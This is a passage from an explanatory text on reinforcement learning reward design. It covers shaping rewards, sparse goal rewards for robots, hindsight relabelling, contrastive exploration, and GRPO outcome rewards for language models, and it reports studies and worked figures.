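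If the agent can collect the reward for a milestone repeatedly, it may never reach the goal. In another of the paper's examples, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and every step that ends in an intermediate state gives 100. With γ = 0.9, staying in that state forever gives a discounted return of 1,000.

A small game of Pacman shows the difference in practice. The player has to eat all the food without being caught by a ghost, and each piece of food can be eaten only once. Winning paid 10 and losing cost 10 throughout. The table gives the share of games won after Q-learning:

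| Added reward | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per piece of food | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per piece of food | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 per piece of food and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the agent for food made it learn much faster, although the agent without that reward had nearly caught up by the end. With a survival reward, which it could collect on every step, the agent learned to dodge the ghost instead of eating.

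Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, looked for the state rewards that teach a known best policy fastest. They worked with the *action gap*, the difference in Q-value between the best action and the next best, and took the smallest gap in any state. On a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, they compared a goal reward of 1, a step penalty of 1, and a combination of both:

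| Reward | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0.0024 |
| Step penalty | 0.0485 |
| Both | 0.0509 |

The gap is smallest farthest from the goal, where a wasted step matters least. Under the step penalty, a wasted step adds one more penalty at the end of the journey, which discounting shrinks to 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. Under the goal reward, it delays the reward by one step, which reduces the return by a twentieth as much. As expected from the gaps, Q-learning learned faster with the step penalty and with the combination than with the goal reward alone.

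The gap can't be the whole explanation, though. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would make its gap as large as the step penalty's, but if the values started at 0, the agent's first search would still be random.

Sowerby and colleagues then put a subgoal on every third state. The reward was −1 for an ordinary step, 1 for the goal and −0.7 for reaching a subgoal. This constant bonus made Q-learning slower than the combined reward with no subgoals. A likely reason is that the agent could revisit the subgoals: just after it passed one, going back gave the highest immediate reward. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal made learning significantly faster. A carefully computed reward for every state also did, but another dense reward, with an action gap near 0, did much worse. The researchers found the good rewards by linear programming with full knowledge of the chain and its best policy,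 which a designer with a new problem doesn't have.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most designers try a reward, watch what the agent does, and adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 experienced practitioners surveyed had designed their latest reward function this way. A reward designed like this risks suiting only the learning algorithm on which it was tested.

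Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it may become thirsty again. Its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again.

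The rankings barely agreed, scoring between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 400,000 steps of training, it kept the agent fed for about 94,000 steps with γ = 0.8, but for only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99. Part of this difference may come from a change in the task rather than in learning speed, since the discount factor helps determine which policy is best. But the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, and rankings under different learning rates agreed just as little. Comparisons between four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions gave similar results, with an agreement of at most 0.25.

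They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly students, to design a reward for this task. Of the final designs, 53% had the wrong best policy when food and water were in opposite corners. This usually happened because people scored each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up the reward the agent could collect over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that is better than being both, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

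Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and settled on one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Counting all 15 as cases of overfitting relies on a loose definition, since a single better result is enough. A more informative result is that 97% of all participants added extra rewards, even though every available algorithm could learn the task from the true score alone.

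The habit extends to published work. Knox reports a review of 19 papers on self-driving cars, 13 of which added rewards for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane. The reviewers could examine eight of those 13 in full, and none of the eight used a method known to preserve the best policy. Seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. Knox advises designers to write the reward for the task first and keep any shaping separate. They can then plot both returns during training and notice if the agent is collecting more bonuses without getting better at the task.

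## When do agents in games, simulations and robots learn from a goal reward alone?

An agent can learn from a sparse reward alone if its untrained policy already reaches the goal occasionally. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated and real robots. Their agents learned more slowly with a penalty for each step until the goal than with a dense reward, but ended up with better policies. If the untrained policy practically never reaches the goal, standard methods usually fail, and the agent needs another way to get started.

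### Three rewards for one reaching task

In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a target on a plane. The target is larger in the easy version than in the hard one. Vasan and colleagues set up the task in three ways:

| | Dense reward | Contact reward | Step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the target | Minus the distance to it | 0 | -1 |
| Inside the target | 1 | 1 | -1 until the fingertip has almost stopped |
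| End of the episode | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000 steps | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

With the step penalty, an arm that runs out of time moves to a new starting position, but the target stays the same and the penalties keep adding up. The arm therefore can't escape the penalties by timing out, as the other agent could by jumping into a pit. If the time limit is 100 steps and each reset adds a penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of -385.

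They trained 30 agents on each version with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns a policy and Q-values from stored experience. Agents learned fastest with the dense reward, somewhat slower with the contact reward, and slowest with the step penalty, where learning also varied most from run to run. After training, however, the step-penalty agents performed best, reaching the target about three times as fast in the easy version and twice as fast in the hard one, and staying there longer. Even when scored by the dense reward, they matched the dense-reward agents in the easy version and beat them in the hard one.

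The three versions differ in more than the reward, so the experiment can't show how much the reward contributed. Only the step-penalty agents had to stop in the target to finish, which may be why they stayed there longer. Episode length may matter too. An agent that reaches the target early in a 1,000-step episode spends most of its time there and learns little more about how to reach it. The contact reward also favours the quickest route, provided the arm can stay in the target, so the slower policies learned with it probably reflect incomplete learning rather than a different task.

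On two real robot arms, the difference in speed was much smaller. Vasan and colleagues describe the step-penalty policies as "marginally faster" than those trained with a dense reward, though they again stayed on the target longer.

The requirement to stop matters because a reward for first arrival gives a robot no reason to slow down. The original version of survival learning had this problem because it modeled only the time of first arrival. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves it by requiring the agent to match several goals in a row, so passing through the target at full speed doesn't count.

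### How often the untrained agent reaches the goal

Vasan and colleagues also looked for an early sign that an agent would learn from the step penalty. They let the untrained policy act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal.

This hit rate depends on the time limit as well as the task. A longer limit gives the agent more time to stumble on the goal, but it can leave the agent stuck for longer somewhere unhelpful. Vasan and colleagues tried several limits in simulation on Reacher and on Ball-in-Cup, where the agent must swing a ball on a string into a cup. Agents learned better with the limits that produced more hits, so they recommend tuning the time limit like any other setting of the learning algorithm. Tuning it is safe in their version of the task because a timeout doesn't end the episode.

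One working rule is that reaching the goal 10 times in 20,000 steps is enough for the agent to learn from the goal reward alone. The agent stores its last 100,000 steps, so at this rate about 50 of the stored steps reach the goal. Each update uses 256 stored steps chosen at random, so about one update in eight includes a success. The threshold might be different with a smaller memory or smaller updates.

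The rule distinguishes between the two 20-step corridors in the earlier section on random search. In the ordinary corridor, a random agent needs 420 steps on average to reach the goal, so it gets there about 48 times in 20,000 steps. In the other corridor, every mistake sends the agent back to the start, so it needs about two million steps on average and is expected to reach the goal 0.01 times in 20,000 steps.

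They then chose time limits for four real robots, which had to learn from camera images without any earlier training:

| Robot | Task | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Move the camera on its wrist close to a bean bag | 3 seconds | 12.6 | 60,000 |
| | | 6 seconds | 13.0 | |
| | | 30 seconds | 7.8 | |
| UR5 arm | Move the fingertip to a red blob on a screen | 6 seconds | 14.4 | 100,000 |
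| Create, a wheeled robot | Drive up to a green sticky note | 15 seconds | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot | Drive up to its charger | 30 seconds | 11 | 160,000 |

All four robots learned their tasks, with five training runs each. Vector needed 4.4 hours of movement, and the others needed roughly an hour, not counting resets and battery charging. Counting the hits beforehand took between 13 and 33 minutes per robot, so the test takes little time compared with a failed training run.

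The robot results show that about 10 hits were enough for these tasks, but not that an agent with fewer would have failed, because Vasan and colleagues selected set-ups with enough hits. The tasks were also fairly easy to solve by accident. The Franka arm, taking 25 steps per second, reached the bean bag about once a minute by moving randomly.

### Later comparisons with dense rewards

In some later experiments, a dense reward sped up learning without improving the result. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal until one of its axes of symmetry lined up with an X-ray beam. The agent saw only the pattern of spots the crystal produced on a detector. Its dense reward depended on how much closer each turn brought the crystal to the right orientation, with 100 points for success. An agent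 trained instead with a penalty of 1 per step and the same 100 points for success learned more slowly but performed just as well by the end of training. The researchers kept the dense reward for their robot because it made training faster and more reliable.

*WoVR* (2026), which improves already trained robot policies inside a learned simulator, instead rewarded only success in its main experiments. It compared a small network that judged only whether the robot had succeeded with a two-billion-parameter vision-language model that scored progress. The progress scores made the robot improve faster at first, but both versions reached similar final performance. *WoVR* used the success signal because simulated attempts took about three times as long with the larger model.

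A program can also learn a dense reward from the sparse one. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) train a network to distinguish successful episodes from failed ones, then reward the policy for visiting situations typical of successes. They prove that adding this reward doesn't change the best policy. Simulated and real robots improved significantly faster with the learned reward than with the sparse reward alone. The method needs some successes, so it mainly helps an agent that already reaches the goal sometimes.

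Competition can make a sparse reward more useful. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones trained alone with a sparse reward did not often beat drones trained with a dense one. Drones trained by racing each other for a sparse reward won 91% of their races on average, possibly because a beginner can beat another beginner long before it can fly well, so a reward for getting ahead is easier to earn than one for a fast lap.

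Tasks that take many steps or involve handling objects remain difficult. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) compares standard methods with one that trains a group of policies on a graded measure of how nearly each run satisfies a formal description of the task. Some standard methods did about as well as the new one on tasks that mainly involved reaching one place before a deadline. On the Unlock task, the new method succeeded 88% of the time, while the widely used algorithms SAC and PPO never succeeded.

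### Learning from failed attempts

A robot that pushes a box to the wrong place has still learned how to push a box to that place. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, use this fact to get a learning signal from failures. The policy and the Q-values take the goal as an additional input, so one network can learn to reach many different goals. Training then works as follows:

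1. Choose a goal and let the agent try to reach it.
2. Store every step of the attempt, together with the goal and the reward.
3. Choose a second goal that the agent did reach, such as the state in which the attempt ended.
4. Store the same steps again with the second goal, and recalculate the rewards as if the agent had been aiming for it.
5. Update the networks using both sets of records.

The second set of records is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do.

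Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Every action flips one bit, and the agent receives -1 per step until the row matches a target. Suppose the row is 0000, the target is 0111, and the agent flips the first, third, second and first bits. It ends at 0110 and fails, but the last flip would have succeeded if the target had been 0110. After many such examples, a network can learn to flip a bit that differs from the target, even for targets the agent has never reached. A table with a separate entry for every goal couldn't generalise this way.

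Without relabelling, a standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task only for rows of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible states. With relabelling, it solved rows of up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible states. The step penalty doesn't enable the standard agent to solve rows that long, because they have far too many states to try one after another.

The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Relabelling worked best when the second goals were states that the agent reached later in the same attempt. It also helped when every attempt had the same original goal, but training with many goals was faster. On a real arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials at first,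 and in all five after the researchers retrained it with small random errors in its observations.

Simple dense rewards based on the distance between the object and its target failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that these rewards punished the arm for moving the object the wrong way before the arm could control it. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all.

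Relabelling changes the goals in the stored data, and therefore the rewards recorded with them, but not the task the designer set. It has several requirements:

- The task must allow many possible goals, and a program must be able to work out which goal a given state satisfies. This is easy for the position of a box but harder for camera images, and Vasan and colleagues consider the method limited in tasks that rely on vision.
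- The algorithm must be able to learn from actions chosen for a different goal. Q-learning can do this, but the basic policy gradient method can't.
- Failed attempts must produce useful variety. If the arm never moves the box, every second goal is "leave the box where it is".

The last problem arose in the lifting task. At first the researchers could train the arm only by starting half of the episodes with the box already in its grip. They later found this unnecessary if some of the original goals were on the table.

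Random outcomes can also mislead the agent. Suppose a lever opens door A with probability 0.8 and door B with probability 0.2. Every relabelled record with door B as its goal comes from a pull that happened to open door B, so an agent learning from these records alone would learn that the lever always opens it. Records of pulls that failed to open door B when it was the original goal can correct this, but only if the agent has enough of them.

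Relabelling is still in use. *GCHR* (2025), for example, builds on it to help agents learn from less experience.

### One hard goal and no other reward

Some agents can learn even if random actions never reach the goal. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave an agent one example of the goal state, such as a block lying in the correct bin, and no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. Three of the four tasks used a simulated robot arm. In each of these, a random policy had no successes in 600,000 episodes, or 75 million steps. The trained agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 to 15,895 episodes, depending on the task.

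Their method, single-goal contrastive learning, uses two networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers, or vectors. The first network produces a vector φ(s, a) for a state and an action, and the second produces a vector ψ(g) for a possible future state g. For each stored step, the program picks a state that the agent reached later in the same episode. Training raises the product φ(s, a) · ψ(g) for that state and lowers it for unrelated states from the agent's memory. After enough training,

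φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log Q(s, a, g) - log ρ(g)

Q(s, a, g) is the Q-value when the agent receives a reward for being in g, and ρ(g) is how often g appears among the future states in memory. The last term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest product also has the highest Q-value.

When the agent updates its policy from memory, it practises reaching many of the states it has visited, but whenever it acts, it aims for the one hard goal. Trained this way, the arm first learned to move its hand around, then to push the block, and finally to pick it up and place it. Liu and colleagues had expected the method to fail, because the agent's memory contains no evidence of which actions lead to the goal until the agent has reached it, and nothing in the method explicitly rewards exploration.

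The method did better than the same algorithm with easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. SAC rarely reached the goal in any task, whether with a sparse reward, a dense reward or hindsight relabelling. The hit rate is therefore a useful predictor for agents like those of Vasan and colleagues, but not a general limit on what can be learned.

In Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, the researchers explain where the exploration comes from. Under an idealised assumption about the trained vectors, they prove that the policy maximises a hidden reward for each state s it visits, namely

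ψ(s) · ψ(g)

This measures how similar the vector for s is to the vector for the goal. The agent therefore heads for states to which its networks assign vectors similar to the goal's, even if those states are far from the goal in the environment.

At the start of training, nearly all states have similar vectors, so they all look like the goal. Training then has to make the vectors of visited states different enough to tell the states apart. The part they share with the goal's vector doesn't help with this, and because the vectors have a fixed length, it leaves less room for differences, so training gradually removes it. Visited states then look less like the goal, and the agent moves on to states it hasn't visited. Once the agent reaches the goal, training makes the vectors of states on the successful route more similar to the goal's, because the goal now follows those states, and the agent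 repeats the route.

The researchers proved the first half of this account for a simplified case in which the goal's vector stays fixed, but they only observed the second half in experiments. The whole process resembles the optimistic starting values described earlier, which make every untried action look good until the agent tries it.

They also tested the explanation by changing the vectors directly. In a maze of four rooms, they gave one patch the same vector as the goal. The agent visited the patch far more often, and frequently detoured through it even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave all the states in one room the opposite vector, the agent avoided the room and took another route.

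The exploration doesn't depend on neural networks. A version that stored one vector per state in a table also explored well in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. When the researchers replaced the vectors with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. Unlike separate scores, short vectors force the states to share information. This fits an earlier result by Liu and colleagues, whose method stopped working well when they replaced its two vectors with a single network that took the state, action and goal together.

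The explanation gives no guarantee about how long learning takes. In the worst case, the agent might have to search every state before it finds the goal, although this did not happen in the experiments. The method also applies only to tasks that a designer can describe with an example of the goal state. The agent learns its own measure to replace the external reward, and collects all of its data while aiming for one goal.

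### Closer starts, frontiers and novelty

A designer who can choose where episodes begin can make the goal easy to find by starting the agent next to it. In the chain where the agent needs 20 correct moves and any wrong move ends the episode, a random agent starting from the beginning succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 episodes. If it starts one move from the goal, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that move, the designer can start it two moves away, and so on. If the agent remembers each correct move after one success, learning the whole chain takes about 40 episodes on average.

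Starting the agent near the goal changes the data it collects but not the goal or the reward. The designer has to know which states are near the goal and be able to put the agent in them, which is easier in a simulator than on a real robot. Oppliger and colleagues used this method for their less symmetrical crystals. Training began with starting orientations within 15 degrees of the target in each direction. Whenever the success rate passed 90%, the range grew by another 15 degrees, up to 90 degrees. The trained agents needed fewer turns than agents trained on the full range from the beginning. Since the agents also had a dense reward, the test doesn't show how much closer starts would help with a goal reward alone.

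Vasan and colleagues demonstrated a related approach on two of their robot arms. It changes the goal instead of the starting state, by making the goal test lenient at first and stricter as training proceeds.

If the designer doesn't know the way to the goal, the agent can return to the edge of the area it has explored and continue from there. Go-Explore, an earlier method, does this by remembering promising states and going back to them before exploring further. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) points out that Go-Explore relies on task-specific rules to decide which states are promising.

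In their own method, the agent keeps a list of states and actions that it has rarely or never tried. At the start of an episode, it picks a subgoal from this list, preferring those that it estimates from its Q-values to be easy to reach and close to the main goal. It heads first for the subgoal, then for the main goal. The method changes the agent's temporary goals and the data it collects, but not the reward, which was a step penalty in their tests.

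On small grids with a hallway that required an exact sequence of moves, the method found the goal in all ten runs and did about as well as the best alternative, a novelty bonus. On a grid with four rooms, the novelty bonus was better at reaching the main goal. The method's clearest advantage was in reaching other, randomly chosen places, which matters only if the designer wants an agent for more than one task. The method relies on counting visits to each state, so for now it works only in environments with a limited number of discrete states and actions.

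A novelty bonus, by contrast, changes the reward by adding to it when the agent visits unfamiliar states. For example, the agent might receive an extra α/√N on its Nth visit to a state, where α sets the size of the bonus. By the hundredth visit, the bonus has fallen to a tenth of α. Bonuses based on estimated visit counts gave what were then the best results on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. But in the robot tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues, a bonus of this kind led to some progress only with the sliding puck. They also argue that it wouldn't help with long rows of bits, because the agent could keep finding new states without getting closer to the target.

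Unlike potential shaping, a novelty bonus can change which behaviour is best while the bonus lasts. Some versions reward the agent for seeing things it can't predict. If the environment contains a television showing random noise, the picture never becomes predictable, and the agent may keep watching it instead of looking for the goal.

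## Why can language models learn from a reward for the final answer?

When reinforcement learning starts, a language model usually reaches the right answer much more often than an agent that acts at random. Developers have already trained it to predict the next token in a large collection of text, so it can write plausible solutions to many problems, and some of them are right. Reinforcement learning then makes the right ones more common. If the model never gets a problem right, it learns nothing about that problem from a reward for the final answer.

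### Writing as a series of actions

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses the model of text generation introduced earlier, in which the state is the question and the text so far, and each new token is an action. The state and the action together determine the next state. Both can also be recovered from the next state, because its last token is the action and the rest is the previous state. A state reward, received on entering a state, can therefore make every distinction that a transition reward can, so the three forms of reward largely coincide. The reward can also depend on anything the model wrote earlier, because the state includes the whole text.

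When the model uses tools, however, its query doesn't determine the result, so the next state s' can be random. A reward that depends on the result therefore has to depend on s' as well. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) study agents of this kind, which receive search results, error messages or measurements as they work, in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*

The outcome reward is a goal reward, normally without discounting, so the expected return is the probability of a correct answer. A model that picked tokens at random from 50,000 possibilities would almost never earn the reward, because it would produce a particular ten-token answer only about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Training on text makes nearly all ten-token strings extremely unlikely, which leaves far fewer answers to search.

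### From a group of answers to an update

The most widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes G answers to a question, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward R of 1 or 0.
3. Each answer receives an advantage, A = (R - mean) / (standard deviation), where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.
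4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

If eight of 16 answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1 and the others -1. If only one is correct, it has an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others -0.26. A failed answer therefore contributes to the update as long as another answer in its group succeeded. If all the answers fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect. (The algorithm adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

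How often this happens depends on the model's success rate on the question, p. A group of 16 contains both successes and failures with probability 1 - p¹⁶ - (1 - p)¹⁶:

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures | √(p(1 - p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 99.997% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 81.5% | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 14.9% | 0.10 |
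| 0.999 | 1.6% | 0.03 |

The last column measures the average strength of the update. In a large group, a share p of the answers is correct, each with an advantage of (1 - p)/√(p(1 - p)), and a share 1 - p is wrong, each with an advantage of -p/√(p(1 - p)). The average update is therefore

√(p(1 - p)) × (g₊ - g₋)

where g₊ is the average change that makes a correct answer more likely, and g₋ the average change that makes a wrong one more likely. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, use this relation to explain why questions that a model answers correctly about half the time teach it the most. Some versions of the algorithm, including the one Prakash and Buvanesh use, don't divide by the standard deviation. The first factor is then p(1 - p), so a question with a success rate of 0.001 has 1/250 of the weight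 of one with a success rate of 0.5, instead of about 1/16.

Learning is slow but possible when the model's success rate on a question is 0.001. If the model samples 16 answers to each of 1,000 such questions, about 16 of the questions will get at least one correct answer. For a single question, the model needs 693 answers to have an even chance of at least one success. If the success rate is zero, sampling more answers doesn't help.

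### DeepSeek-R1 and current practice

Until 2025, developers mainly used reinforcement learning to make language models follow instructions in ways people liked. The reward came from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a shift since then to "verifiable" rewards, which a fixed program computes by checking the answer.

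The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company first made a model called R1-Zero by taking a model trained only to predict text and training it with GRPO, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that simple rules set the reward based on whether the answer was correct or the code worked, and on whether the model used the required format. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

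The developers fixed this in R1 by adding other kinds of training. They started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then used rewards for accuracy, format and consistent language. Next they trained the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of its own answers, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also used learned preference rewards. R1-Zero is therefore the better evidence that a reward for final answers can produce reasoning, although its reward also depended partly on format and its starting model was already very capable.

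By 2026, rewarding the final answer had become a standard way to train models to reason. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls GRPO a natural default for such training and lists programs that can check the answers, including software tests and theorem provers. GRPO is popular partly because it doesn't need a second network to estimate values. That network is typically as large as the model, so leaving it out roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training.

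Some training programs discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) did this for its dense reward, but not for its comparison run with a reward of 0 or 1, because resampling would have hidden the stall the comparison was meant to reveal. Another approach is to predict the model's success rate on each question and train on the questions with predicted rates nearest 0.5. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on one small model and 0.8 on another, for the same number of generated tokens. Standard GRPO came within half a point of these results when it started with twice the learning rate.

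For capable models, too many successes can be as much of a problem as too few. Kim and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics questions, 128 times each. It answered 2,455 of them correctly every time and another 2,147 at least 121 times. Training on these 2,147 questions barely changed its average score on five mathematics tests, from 40.6% to 40.7%. When the model instead had to continue from partway through a wrong answer to each question, at a point from which it recovered about half the time, training raised the score to 44.5%. This was slightly higher than the score after training on the same number of new, medium-difficulty questions. The method keeps the same reward but makes the task harder. Starting a robot closer to its goal makes the task easier, but both methods aim to bring the success rate nearer to a half.

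### When the model never succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh tested what happens when the hit rate is zero. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with branches leading out from a central point. The model receives a list of connections and has to write the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. With ten branches of length ten, their 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded during training. A model that could follow a branch reliably would succeed one time in ten by guessing which one to take, so their model evidently couldn't follow a branch reliably.

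They tried four methods, each for up to 1,000 rounds of training or 24 hours, and gave the two slowest about five times as long in further runs:

- A version of GRPO with only the outcome reward.
- VinePPO, which rewards each step according to how much it changes the model's chance of success. It estimates this chance by letting the model finish the solution several times from before and after the step.
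- Progress rewards, which do the same but let a different model finish the solution.
- Best-of-N training, which rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right, to encourage variety.

All four failed completely, although three of them were meant to help with rare rewards. All four worked on a smaller graph with three branches of length three, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

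The failure of VinePPO shows that a reward for each step isn't necessarily a dense reward. If the model fails every time it finishes a solution, its estimated chance of success is 0 before and after every step, so every step earns 0. For progress rewards, the researchers tried two stronger helper models, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half or more of the steps then earned a nonzero reward, but the model still didn't learn the task, and its answers often degenerated into repetition. The researchers suspect that the helpers were too different from the model being trained, so a step that was useful to a helper may have been useless to a model that couldn't continue from there.

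Adding easier problems to the training set let the model learn the task without any change to the algorithm or the reward. When half of the training graphs had five branches of length five, the model learned to solve the large ones too. Not all easier problems helped. When they had only two branches, the model learned to look at two branches and then answer, and when their branches had a length of only two, it learned to look up the answer in the list. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. Mixing all the sizes worked, so a designer doesn't have to know in advance which sizes will help.

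One of the helper models had trained only on graphs with five branches of length five, yet it solved about 65% of the large graphs. The study tested only one kind of puzzle and one starting model, and the method works only if the model can already solve some version of the task occasionally.

A study of video models found a similar dependence on the starting success rate. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, so its actions are these steps instead of tokens. It had already trained on videos of correct solutions. In FlowFree, one of the puzzles, the player connects pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill the grid without crossing. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved when the reward was 1 for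 a correct solution and 0 otherwise:

| Training steps | Mazes | FlowFree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 67.2 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 68.9 | 2.5 |
| 600 | 70.1 | 2.4 |
| 800 | 71.5 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 72.9 | 2.5 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on FlowFree to the rarity of successes within a group, but this is probably not the whole explanation. If every puzzle had a success rate of 2.4%, about 32% of their groups of 16 would contain a success. Either the successes were concentrated in a few easy puzzles, so most groups contained none, or the remaining signal was too weak to matter in 1,000 steps.

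A dense reward raised the score on FlowFree to 7.9%. It gave partial credit for leaving the dots in place, connecting cells of the same colour, joining the right pairs and filling the grid. On mazes it scored 72.2%, no better than the sparse reward. The dense reward could help with FlowFree because it came from the rules of the puzzle, so some failed attempts could earn more than others. VinePPO's step rewards couldn't do this because they depended on the model succeeding.

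### Why easy problems help with hard ones

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that a model can learn quickly when its training includes easy problems and barely learn without them. Their task uses a graph of two separate chains, each with n points connected by arrows. The model receives all the arrows in jumbled order and a starting point, and has to name the last point of the chain containing that starting point. It writes one point at a time until it writes the last point of either chain, and receives a reward of 1 if that point is the correct answer. An easy problem is one that starts near the end of a chain.

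They also prove, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, that a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers can't always solve the task in one step, so it has to write down intermediate points. The reward doesn't depend on which points it writes, and a model that moves back and forth along the right chain can earn just as much as one that goes straight to the end.

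Since there are only two possible endings, even a confused model is right about half the time. The group almost always contains both successes and failures, and yet a model trained only on hard problems learns almost nothing. A simplified version of the task shows why. Suppose that each step moves forward along the chain with probability q, and otherwise jumps somewhere random, after which both endings are equally likely. The probability of success from k steps away is then

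q^k + ½(1 - q^k) = ½(1 + q^k)

The table shows how much the model gains from a small improvement in q:

| Steps to the end | Success rate with q = 0.6 | Increase if q rises to 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.50002 | 0.000007 |
| 50 | 0.5 + 4 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

On a long problem, the model almost certainly makes a jump somewhere, so success barely depends on whether its steps were good. In the formula for the average update, the first factor is at its maximum, but g₊ - g₋ is nearly zero because correct and wrong answers look alike. On short problems, better steps do earn more reward, and the same steps solve long problems. If practice on two-step problems raises q to 0.99, the success rate from 20 steps away rises to 91%.

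Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two theorems about the full task. In the first, a share c of the training problems start within some fixed distance of the end. The training time needed to make every step a forward step with probability at least 1 - ε then grows no faster than n²/(cε²), and the model also solves problems longer than any it trained on. In the second, every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of n steps from the end, and the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

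The proofs assume a very simple one-layer transformer, exact gradients, and a slight initial preference for moving forward. The first theorem also excludes problems of medium difficulty, though the researchers think this is a limitation of the proof, and their experiments worked without this exclusion.

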